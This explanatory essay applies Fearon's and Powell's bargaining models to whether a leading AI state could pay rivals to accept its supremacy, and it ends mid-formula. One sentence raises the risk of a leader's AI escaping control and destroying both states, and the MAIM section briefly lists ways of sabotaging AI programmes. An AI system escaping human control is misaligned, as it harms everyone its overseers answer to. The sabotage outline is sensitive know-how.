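# Paying rivals to accept a lead in advanced AI: side payments, issue linkage and the problem of credible promises

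## What it would mean to pay rivals to accept an AI lead

A side payment is something of value that one party gives another to get it to accept an outcome it would otherwise resist. In the politics of advanced AI, it is whatever a state with a commanding lead might offer its rivals in the hope that they accept the lead rather than fight over it. The theory comes largely from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states ever go to war, given that war harms both sides and they could in principle agree beforehand on whatever the fighting would settle. His answer covers both side payments and the main reason to doubt that they would work here.

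The lead discussed here is AI supremacy, an advantage in advanced AI big enough to give its holder lasting superiority over other states. Suppose one state, the leader, expects to reach that point within a few years, and a second state, the rival, can see it coming. The rival can race, spending whatever it takes to get there first or at least stay close. It can also sabotage the leader's programme, for example by hacking its data centres or targeting its staff, attack openly, or acquiesce. The leader wants acquiescence because a race tempts both states to skimp on safety, and sabotage or open attack could destroy what it is trying to build and start a wider war.

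Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, discuss the risk that one state will attack another's programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people across a broad range of tasks. One contributor, Karl Mueller, describes three ways a state might prevent such an attack. It can protect its facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten retaliation, or reassure and reward the rival so that not attacking looks better. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may never find out who did it. Side payments are a kind of reward. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, in effect proposes a side payment when he suggests early access to AI's commercial benefits as one incentive for states to keep to common safety standards.

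### Where the leading states stand

The United States and China are the two states most likely to face each other in this way, and in late 2026 the United States is ahead. Its lead is widest in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) of the research group Epoch AI report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global AI computing capacity has landed in the US since 2022, and about 10% in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, their colleagues Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it is equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they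 expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) do not think Huawei is likely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

China trails the US by much less in model performance than in data centres. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around 3% in October, the smallest on record. Both figures come from interested parties, and they measure the gap differently. A gap of a few percent in performance can still take months to close. The frontier has also moved since then, as Bogaart and colleagues note, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on Epoch AI's index of general capability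 from 169 to 174 in November.

The argument shouldn't assume that the leader is American, though. Much of the American advantage rests on export controls, and *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) describes new rules that restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries. The experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) think the curbs hurt China in the short term and give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip development. China also has spare electricity for data centres, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one*, think could help it narrow the gap. A breakthrough in method or some years of faster chip-making could put China ahead, and the bargaining problem would look the same with the roles reversed.

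### Why supremacy might be indivisible

States bargain most easily when they can settle on something between their demands. They can move a border ten kilometres further east, or set a tariff at 12% when one side wanted 20% and the other 5%. AI supremacy may not allow such a compromise. An even split would leave neither state with a lead, and a small lead can compound. Better AI systems do more of the research that produces the next systems, and the income they earn pays for more chips, so a state that is slightly ahead at the right moment may pull further ahead every month.

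The extreme end of that process is what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority so great that no other state or coalition can constrain its holder. At most one of two rival states can have it.

Scholars dispute whether AI could confer such an advantage. Fearon himself doubts it in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a state without AGI remains dangerous to invade if it can still destroy some of the attacker's cities, and that if missile defences improved greatly, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory instead. If he is right, an AI lead is a matter of degree like other military leads, and much of the difficulty disappears. But Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a rival that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may attack anyway.

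### The bargaining model of war

Fearon's model shows exactly how an indivisible prize affects a negotiation. Two states, A and B, disagree over an issue whose possible settlements run from 0 to 1. A wants a settlement near 1 and B wants one near 0. In a territorial dispute, the number could be the share of the land A gets. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the winner imposes its favourite outcome. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, both positive and in the same units as the prize.

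In the simplest case each state is risk-neutral, which means that it values a settlement in proportion to its share and cares only about the average result of a gamble. The value of war is then:

- for A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A, or p − c_A
- for B: 1 − p − c_B

A prefers a settlement x to fighting if x is greater than p − c_A. B gets 1 − x, and prefers that to fighting if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, that is, if x is less than p + c_B. Both states therefore prefer any settlement between p − c_A and p + c_B, the bargaining range, to war. The range has width c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever that sum is positive, whatever the balance of power. If A becomes stronger, the range shifts in A's favour.

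Fearon illustrates the point with two parties who have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each expects 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 from fighting, so neither should accept less than $30. Both do better than fighting if one party's share is between $30 and $70, a range of $40 that equals their combined cost of fighting.

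In the model, the range of splits both sides would accept depends on the cost of fighting relative to the prize. If the prize rises to $1,000 and fighting still costs each side $20, each expects $480 from war and would accept any split that gives it between $480 and $520. That range is $40 wide, or 4% of the prize, down from 40%. A prize as great as AI supremacy would also narrow the range, though a war between nuclear powers would do so much damage that the range might well still be wide.

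Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the states do not enjoy risk, which he finds easy to grant (states that dislike risk would accept an even wider range of settlements). The second is that they see the odds in roughly the same way, which they must do to find the range. If both parties in the example were certain of victory, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. AI makes that sort of disagreement plausible, since a state can keep its best models to itself and leave a rival guessing. The third is that feasible settlements exist all the way from 0 to 1, and AI supremacy causes the most trouble for this assumption.

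### What happens when nobody can split the prize

If the $100 is replaced by a single object that is worth $100 to either party and can't be divided, the only possible settlements are that A gets it or B gets it. The party left without it would get nothing, but can expect $30 from fighting, so it fights. The bargaining range still runs from 0.3 to 0.7, but neither settlement falls inside it. An indivisible issue is a disputed thing like this one, which allows only a few settlements, none of them in the bargaining range. Fighting leaves the parties with an expected $60 between them from an object worth $100.

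An indivisible prize does not always lead to war. B lets A have the prize if p + c_B is greater than 1, meaning that B expects fighting to cost it more than it stands to win. If the leader has a 90% chance of prevailing and the rival's costs are 0.2, the rival's value for war is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so it acquiesces without payment. If the leader has an 80% chance and each side's costs are 0.1, the rival's value for war is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it will not acquiesce unless it is paid. The leader expects 0.7 from war and would get 1 if the rival acquiesced, so it would gain by paying anything less than 0.3, and the rival would accept anything over 0.1. The size of the payment depends on how much trouble the rival can make, not on what is fair.

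A rival that wrecks the leader's data centres keeps the world roughly as it was, and perhaps gains time for its own programme, but does not itself gain supremacy. For AI, 0 on the scale therefore stands for a world in which the leader fails to gain supremacy, and p for the chance that the leader's programme survives the rival's best efforts to stop it.

### Side payments, linkage and the timing of payment

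A side payment can bring a settlement back inside the range. Let A take the object and give B $40 from other funds:

| Outcome | A's value | B's value | Who would rather fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (expected value) | $30 | $30 | – |
| A takes the object | $100 | $0 | B |
| B takes the object | $0 | $100 | A |
| A takes the object and pays B $40 | $60 | $40 | Neither |

Issue linkage can compensate the rival without money. The two states settle two or more disputes together, so that a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. For instance, the rival might yield on AI while the leader yields on a border dispute or sanctions that the rival cares about more. Fearon argued that side payments and issue linkage leave very few issues truly indivisible.

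A leader could offer rivals four kinds of side payment for accepting its supremacy in AI: guaranteed shares of the wealth that AI produces, security guarantees, territorial or political concessions, and gains in other disputes. These differ in how much the leader gives up and how easily it could take them back. The leader could hand over territory in a day, but it would have to keep paying out a share of AI income long after it stopped needing anyone's consent.

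The timing matters because of what Fearon calls a commitment problem. A deal that is better for both sides than fighting can fail because one side would later gain by breaking it. In the example with the object, A could hand over the $40 at the moment B stepped aside. A state on its way to AI supremacy would have to promise much of the payment now and deliver it later, and by then the state may be too strong for anyone to force it to pay. A rival that expects the leader to default has a reason to consider a preventive attack, meaning an attack, including sabotage, that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. This is true even if both states would have been better off with the deal.

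## Fearon's argument that side payments make almost anything divisible

Fearon lists three possible causes of war between rational states: commitment problems, bluffing about hidden strength and resolve, and indivisibility, which he finds the least convincing. He thinks that states usually have some way to compromise, and that when they fail, the nature of the issue is seldom to blame. Teachers of the subject now commonly agree. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility*, a short page for students, presents indivisibility as a cause of war only in theory.

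### How states can create a compromise

Fearon observes that most disputes concern several things at once and can end in many ways. Two states can't both own an island, but one can own it while the other keeps fishing rights and a say over who builds bases there. AI supremacy also combines several things, including wealth, military strength and influence over other countries, and it comes in degrees. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage that a state might gain from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries but would leave their nuclear deterrents intact. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well and let the state decide its rivals' fate. A leader that stopped at subnuclear dominance would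 leave its rivals weaker than they are today but not helpless. At least one settlement therefore lies between an even balance and total control, provided that rivals can trust the leader to stop there.

States can also pay each other in money or goods, or give way in another dispute. Fearon notes that princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism. In the nineteenth century the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the war began that year anyway. Military threats in the US Senate also seem to have made Napoleon keener to negotiate over Louisiana. The United States was both the buyer and the state that might have taken the land by force, and an AI leader paying its rivals would be in a similar position.

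Even if an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Fearon's example is the Mafia, whose bosses apparently avoided expensive internal wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts among the families. A lottery for AI supremacy could work in principle, but taking turns would work badly because whoever went first could use its turn to stop the others from having theirs.

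Fearon admits that states often find such arrangements difficult or impossible in practice. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years, but Fearon doubts that anyone thought of proposing this. It would also have broken so many conventions that no government could have made it work at home. Nationalism has similarly made territory harder to trade. Statesmen could trade it far more easily at the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15 than after the First World War, because by then their publics cared which state a province belonged to. Fearon concludes that many issues are indivisible in effect, but usually because of domestic politics.

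### Working out a price

Suppose that AI supremacy is worth 100 to each side, which for the rival may simply mean keeping the leader from having it. The rival would win a fight with probability 0.4, and fighting costs each side 15. War is then worth:

- to the leader: 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45
- to the rival: 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25

Neither side will accept getting nothing. But if the leader takes supremacy, the rival will accept any payment above 25 and the leader will pay anything below 55, so a payment between those figures prevents war. A payment of 40 splits the saving from avoiding war equally. The leader ends up with 60 and the rival with 40, each 15 better off than if they had fought.

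### Powell's lottery

Fearon granted that an indivisible issue might, in principle, leave no deal that both sides prefer to war. The political scientist Robert Powell disagrees in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He argues that such a deal always exists, even without side payments, because war is itself a lottery, with added losses from fighting.

In the example, the two states could draw lots for supremacy, with a 60% chance for the leader and 40% for the rival. The expected value of the draw is 60 for the leader and 40 for the rival. War offers the same odds but is worth only 45 and 25, so both should prefer the draw.

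Powell's general version supposes that A would win an indivisible territory with probability p and that fighting would destroy a fraction d of its value. War is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is more for both if d is above zero. This holds however complicated the fighting is, as long as both sides agree on the odds. It holds even for states that enjoy risk, because the lottery offers them the same gamble as the war.

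After the draw, whichever side lost would want to go back on the agreement. A losing rival holds nothing but can still fight for an expected 25, and a losing leader can fight for an expected 45. Each side knows this about the other beforehand. Powell compares this to two firms that could settle a contract dispute by arbitration. Arbitration saves them the cost of a trial only if it is binding, because otherwise the loser goes to court anyway. He concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, and that rational states have two basic reasons for war, not three.

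Side payments have the same problem. A leader that has gained supremacy can refuse to pay, and if it pays the 40 in full beforehand, the rival can keep the payment and then fight for another 25. A bargain is still possible when the prize is indivisible, but the parties need some reason to honor it.

### Commitment problems inside a state

Domestic politics, which Fearon blames for most failures to compromise, can also create a commitment problem. Powell shows this with a model in which one state's government shares power uneasily with an opposition. A deal may benefit the state as a whole but leave the people who must sign it worse off.

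A leader and a rival state dispute a prize worth 100. A fight would destroy a fifth of it, and the rival would win with probability 0.4. If the rival were a single actor, it would accept anything above 0.4 × 80 = 32, and the leader would pay up to 52. But suppose the rival has two factions, and whichever one governs keeps 90% of what the state gets, while the other gets 10%. A government that accepts the leader's offer looks weak and has only a 40% chance of staying in office, so it can expect 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42% of the payment. If it fights and wins, it has a 90% chance of staying in office and can expect 82% of the spoils. War is then worth 0.4 × 80 × 0.82, or about 26, to the government. To match that, the leader would have to offer more than 62, which exceeds the 52 it is willing to pay.

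The opposition would gain from promising the government a bigger share after a peaceful handover, but once in office it would have no reason to keep that promise. The two states could therefore go to war over an internal quarrel in one of them. Eighteenth-century diplomats could sometimes avoid this difficulty because much of what they exchanged went to individuals. Fearon quotes the historian Paul Schroeder, who called "patronage, bribes, and corruption" a major element of international relations at that time. A modern leader would need to offer something the rival's government could defend in public, which probably rules out anything that looks like a bribe.

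### Can anything compensate a state for risking its survival?

The price of 25 to 55 depends on supremacy mattering equally to both sides. The rival's minimum is 0.4 times its own stake, minus 15, so it rises above the leader's maximum of 55 once that stake exceeds 175. A rival that expects the leader's supremacy to end its regime might put its stake at 400. It would then want at least 145, which is more than supremacy is worth to the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to regard a rival's vastly more powerful AI as a threat to its survival, and they criticise plans for an American crash programme for assuming that China would accept a lasting imbalance.

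With stakes that unequal, the rival could pay the leader instead. The leader would give up its bid for anything over 45, and the rival would pay up to 255 to stop it. Few states have anything worth that much to offer, but the rival could limit its own programme in return. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI development in exchange for an American slowdown.

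A rival that cared only about survival would have to compare the risk of destruction under the leader's supremacy with the risk in a war against a nuclear power. If it put the first at 10% and the second at 20%, it should accept the leader's supremacy without any payment. If the figures were reversed, no amount of money would change its mind. The leader would have to offer something that made its supremacy less dangerous, such as a guarantee that the rival could believe.

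Nuclear weapons may already provide much of that protection. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points to North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's, and a tiny economy. Its nuclear forces nevertheless make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its enormous military superiority, has had no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop developing them. If AI leaves that kind of protection in place, a nuclear-armed rival that accepts another state's lead would give up wealth and influence, which the leading state can replace much more easily than security.

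It is even harder to compensate a rival for the risk that the leader loses control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival may fear both that the leader will build a very powerful AI and control it, and that the leader will build one and fail to control it. A share of AI wealth is no use to a rival if the AI destroys both states. A deal could reduce this danger indirectly, because a leader with no close competitor can move more carefully, but the rival would want the agreement to require that care.

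### Claims that people refuse to sell

Several scholars have argued since 1995 that indivisibility is more common than Fearon thought, and Powell discusses three of them. Ron Hassner studied sacred places, which people often see as indivisible by nature, and found that other disputed territory also comes to look indivisible as a quarrel continues. Stacie Goddard argues that the bargaining itself can make territory look indivisible, depending on how each side justifies its claim. Monica Duffy Toft attributes ethnic violence to the indivisibility of the territory at stake.

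Powell accepts that people may bargain harder over some issues than others, but he denies that this explains why they fight. He again answers Toft and the others with the lottery argument. A group willing to fight for a 40% chance of holding its homeland should prefer a lottery that gives it the same chance without any deaths. If the group rejects the lottery, he would suspect that it does so because it fears the other side will not respect the result.

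This works only if people care about who ends up with the land and not about how they get it. A believer may see losing a holy city in battle as a tragedy, drawing lots for it as sacrilege, and an offer of cash for it as an insult. For that person, the war and the lottery are different gambles, even at identical odds. Powell could reply that leaders are rarely so strict, and the long history of negotiated partitions supports this, but his proof does not cover the leaders who are.

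AI supremacy should be easier to bargain over than Jerusalem because it has no long religious history. Goddard's argument still applies, though, because governments can make a claim sacred by the way they talk about it. A government that tells its citizens for years that they must win the AI race or live under foreign rule will struggle to explain why it has accepted money to come second. Not all leaders have gone that far. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. They regard the competition as gradual, with the spread and use of AI mattering as much as the power of the best models. People who think this way would probably be more open to an offer of shared gains than people who expect a single winner.

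### When peace costs more than war

Fearon's model includes the costs of fighting but not the cost of the forces that states maintain to deter an attack. Powell shows that this expense can remove the advantage of a settlement over war. He cites a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the expense of doing so indefinitely would push the country into war or some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country's duty to future generations might require it to start the war at the best available moment.

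The same can happen to the payment of 40, which leaves the leader with 60 and the rival with 40. If each must then spend 20 over the years guarding against the other, they end up with 40 and 20, less than the 45 and 25 they would get from fighting. In this example the deal holds only if guarding costs each side less than 15.

But war saves that expense only if it removes the enemy. Sabotage would not, because the leader could rebuild its data centres and both states would go back to guarding against each other, probably at greater expense than before. A full-scale war might end the rivalry, but between nuclear powers it would cost far more than 15. Eisenhower's reasoning applies better to the leader. A state tired of paying for deterrence may want supremacy because it hopes to end the expense, and that makes it less willing to settle for a lead that leaves its rivals well armed.

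### The price depends on what the rival can threaten

The same example shows how far the price moves with the rival's chance of success and its cost of fighting. The leader's own cost stays at 15 in all of these cases:

| Rival's chance of winning | Rival's cost of fighting | Least the rival would accept | Most the leader would pay to avoid a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 45 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 25 | 55 |
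| 0.2 | 15 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 15 | Nothing (war is worth −5) | 25 |
| 0.4 | 45 | Nothing (war is worth −5) | 55 |

In the last two rows, the rival accepts the lead without payment. A leader moves towards the fourth row by protecting its programme and towards the fifth by credibly threatening retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can already make serious threats against a leader in AI. They expect any state's bid for a strategic monopoly to be sabotaged, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage. Insiders could tamper with training data or chip factories, and hackers could spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling systems and power plants that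 data centres depend on, and finally fire missiles at the data centres themselves, though Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that missiles would be necessary. The leader could build its data centres deep underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff would still be a danger.

If they are right, rivals have a good chance of sabotaging the project at low cost, so the leader would have to pay them a lot to accept its lead. It would also have to satisfy more than one state, because in their account any rival that finds the risk unacceptable can disable the project. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China for sabotage, since it has no other way to compete in AI. A leader that had bought off China might then have to pay Russia too. Other states would notice, and some might build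 up their sabotage forces in the hope of being paid.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, replied to this proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In Mazarr's later summary, they argued that the threat isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could also prevent the attack. Mazarr thinks a standing threat of this kind would make both sides nearly paranoid about each other and ready to attack on a misreading.

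The point about hundreds of targets is strong against missile strikes but weaker against hacking, because a rival doesn't need to hit hundreds of targets to ruin one large training run. Delaney also notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal and that AI computing power is still very centralised. But covert sabotage is hard to bargain with. To get paid for holding back, a rival has to show what it could do, and once it reveals a way into the leader's systems, the leader can close it. Sabotage may also only delay the leader, and Delaney counts it as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. That would still matter a lot to a close follower, since it would cover most of the eight-month gap that CAISI measured between DeepSeek's model and the frontier.

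Delaney estimates the probability of each step, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that it will then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that a leader should take the threat seriously without assuming that it will succeed.

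If the RAND analysis is right, the leader is nearer the fourth row of the table than the first and has less reason to pay. It might still offer something to secure cooperation on safety or avoid an expensive race, but not to prevent an attack. The leader can also try to move down the table. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that conflict is less tempting and progress continues. In the example, cutting the rival's chance from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers both ends of the price range by 20, so protection that costs less than 20 is a better buy than a payment.

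However, protection takes time to build, and rivals can see it being built. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of it could make rivals fear a bid for monopoly, and they suggest that states agree not to attempt it. A leader therefore has much more reason to pay before its data centres are protected than afterwards.

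## Why a promise made before the power shift may not be kept after it

A leader that no longer fears its rivals could stop paying them. Fearon worked out how large a shift in power has to be before a rival would rather fight than rely on the leader's promises.

### Fearon's condition for preventive war

Fearon extends his bargaining model over many periods, which can be treated as years. A is now the rising state (the leader) and B the declining one (the rival). Each year they have a pie worth 1 to divide. A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole pie from then on. A would win with probability p₁ in the first year and a higher probability p₂ in every later year. Both states value a gain next year at δ times the same gain now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Getting the whole pie every year forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ) today, or 10 if δ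 is 0.9.

The derivation starts with the second year and works back:

1. From the second year, war is worth (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c_B to B. A has no reason to ask for less than it can get, so it demands the share that leaves B only just willing to accept, x₂ = p₂ + c_B(1 − δ).
2. In the first year, the most A can do for B is to demand nothing. B then gets the whole pie once and 1 − x₂ in every later year, which is worth 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ) in all.
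3. If B fights in the first year instead, it can expect (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c_B.
4. B attacks if fighting is worth more to it than accepting. Putting in the value of x₂ and multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1 − p₁ − c_B(1 − δ) > 1 − δp₂ − δc_B(1 − δ).

This simplifies to Fearon's condition:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

The left side grows with the shift in power, and the right side grows with B's cost of fighting. Suppose that δ is 0.9, war costs B 0.4, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The left side is then 0.355 and the right side is 0.004, so B attacks. A would demand 99% of the pie from the second year on. Even if A gave B the whole pie in the first year, accepting would be worth 1.09 to B, while fighting is worth 4.6.

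The formula applies only while A's later demand leaves B something. In this example, if war costs B more than 0.5, A can take the whole pie from the second year on, and B gets only the 1 from the first year. B then fights unless war would cost it 4 or more, which is 40% of the dispute's total value.

This can happen even when neither state is malicious or mistaken. In the model, both states know the odds and fully understand each other's motives, which never change. Fearon stresses that B, the declining state, fears the peace it will have to accept once A has grown stronger, rather than a later attack. In his example of the 1991 Gulf War, even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. A rival facing an AI leader could reason in the same way. Even if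 the leader had no wish to invade anyone, the rival would have to accept its terms on trade, technology and disputed territory, because refusing them would be worse.

B has a commitment problem too. If B could commit to fighting in the second year rather than accepting worse terms, A would have to keep offering good terms, and B would have no reason to attack in the first year. But once the second year comes, B will prefer a small share to a war it would almost certainly lose, and A knows this. A rival's warning that it will sabotage the leader's data centres if the payments ever stop has the same weakness.

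Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in practice than the advantage of striking first. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. He also notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid the problem by giving away part of the source of its new strength.

### The most a leader can credibly promise

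In Fearon's version A makes all the demands, so from the second year it keeps everything that the two states save by not fighting. Powell's more general version does not depend on who makes the offers. He works out the most that a rising state could credibly promise under any arrangement. It can hand over the whole pie this year. From next year it will insist on at least as much as it could get by fighting, so it can promise only the remainder:

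best credible promise = the pie now + δ × (total value from next year − what the leader could then secure by fighting)

The rival fights if it can secure more than this by fighting now. Suppose again that δ is 0.9, so the whole stream of pies is worth 10, and that the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The result depends on how much of the prize a war would destroy. (These figures, like the others below, are invented to show how the mechanism works. They are not estimates.)

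| | War destroys 20% | War destroys 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's value from fighting now | 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 3.5 |
| Leader's value from fighting next year | 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6 | 0.95 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.65 |
| What the leader can leave to the rival | 10 − 7.6 = 2.4 | 10 − 6.65 = 3.35 |
| Best credible promise | 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16 | 1 + 0.9 × 3.35 = 4.015 |
| Result | The rival fights | The deal holds |

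In the first column, an even split every year would give each state 5, while war would give each 4. Both would sign such a deal if someone could enforce it. A year later, though, the leader could get 7.6 by fighting and only 5 by keeping the deal. The rival can foresee this, so it attacks before the shift.

The deal is more likely to hold if a war would be more destructive, because that makes attacking now less attractive to the rival and breaking the promise later more harmful to the leader.

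### When the prize grows

AI supremacy should also make the leader much richer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half of the respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that good ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which would slow the economic effects.

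If the yearly pie grows from 1 to 5 starting next year, and war destroys 20%, the total from next year is 50, and the leader could secure 38 of it by fighting. That leaves 12 for the rival, so the best credible promise rises from 3.16 to 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8.

The rival accepts the deal if an attack would only prevent the growth, because fighting is then still worth 4. But if the victor would inherit the growth, the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46 today. The rival can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 46 = 18.4 from fighting, so it attacks. When it is uncertain whether the victor would inherit the growth, the rival does better by attacking if the chance is above 54%.

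Sabotage by a distant rival such as Russia comes closer to leaving nobody with the growth, and it destroys the source of the rival's own payment. A close follower such as China may reach supremacy itself a few months after stopping the leader. Growth should therefore make a distant rival easier to buy off, but it may make China harder to buy off.

All of this assumes that taking back the rival's share would be damaging or risky for the leader. If the leader could coerce the rival with certainty and without losses, it could take all 50, so it could make no credible promise about later years. The most it could credibly promise would fall to 1, the pie it can hand over today, however large the future pie was.

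### A leader that nobody can constrain

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, expects something close to that last case. He thinks that a country that develops superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then hold it to its earlier agreements. Its rivals' sovereignty would depend on its goodwill, and they might rationally prefer to fight first. If the leader could guarantee that it would share the wealth and not use its power against them, Delaney thinks they would find the offer very attractive compared with the risk of a nuclear war.

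His argument depends heavily on how likely such an advantage is. One reader who had looked into the question replied that he would put the probability below 10%, because almost none of the capabilities people imagine would reliably stop a nuclear state from retaliating.

The difference between these estimates could decide whether a deal is possible. Suppose that next year the leader either gains the power to take everything without loss or gains nothing and still has only an even chance of winning a war. The pie doesn't grow, and war destroys 20% of it. The best credible promise is worth 1 to the rival in the first case and 6.4 in the second. Since the rival can get 4 by fighting now, it prefers the deal as long as it puts the chance of total defeat below about 44%. It would therefore fight if it believed Delaney's estimate, but accept the deal if it believed his reader's. This assumes that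 total defeat is worth 0 to the rival. A rival that expected the leader to destroy its regime might value defeat at −10, and would then fight if the chance was above about 17%.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. All three have to be true for the worst outcome, so a leader may only need to reduce the rival's fear below the level at which war looks better, not remove it entirely.

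*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when they believe their survival is at stake. The argument concerns promises not to race to superintelligence, where each state fears that the other will carry on in secret. A leader that has already gained supremacy and owes its rivals money has less reason to break its promise than a state in the middle of a race, because paying them does not put its survival at risk. But if it faces no penalty for breaking the promise, even a small gain is enough reason to do so.

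Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is to end in war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that shape the risk. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of the range of estimates and that of Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

### The same problem inside a country

Economists have studied a similar failure in domestic politics. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome, no matter who holds the rights at the start. A political version would imply that a ruling group never blocks a change that makes the country richer, because the winners could always pay the group to step aside.

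In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu explained why such promises often fail. A government controls the means of enforcement, so no higher court can hold it to its word, and it cannot easily bind itself against its own later interests. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would be in much the same position towards other states. Rendall and colleagues write that such a state could replace anarchy in international relations with hierarchy. It would then be able to enforce agreements, but it would also be the party that owed the money.

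Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) apply the idea to new technology in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*. They argue that powerful groups block a better technology, rather than let it in and tax the proceeds, because they may lose their political power and with it their ability to tax.

In their model, a monopolist that also runs the government can pay a cost C to block a competitor's better technology. If it blocks, it keeps its monopoly profits Π and stays in power with probability q. If it doesn't, it loses the profits and stays in power with a lower probability, s. Being in power is worth T in taxes on citizens, plus R in taxes on the new technology if that has arrived. The monopolist blocks if

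(q − s)T + Π − sR > C

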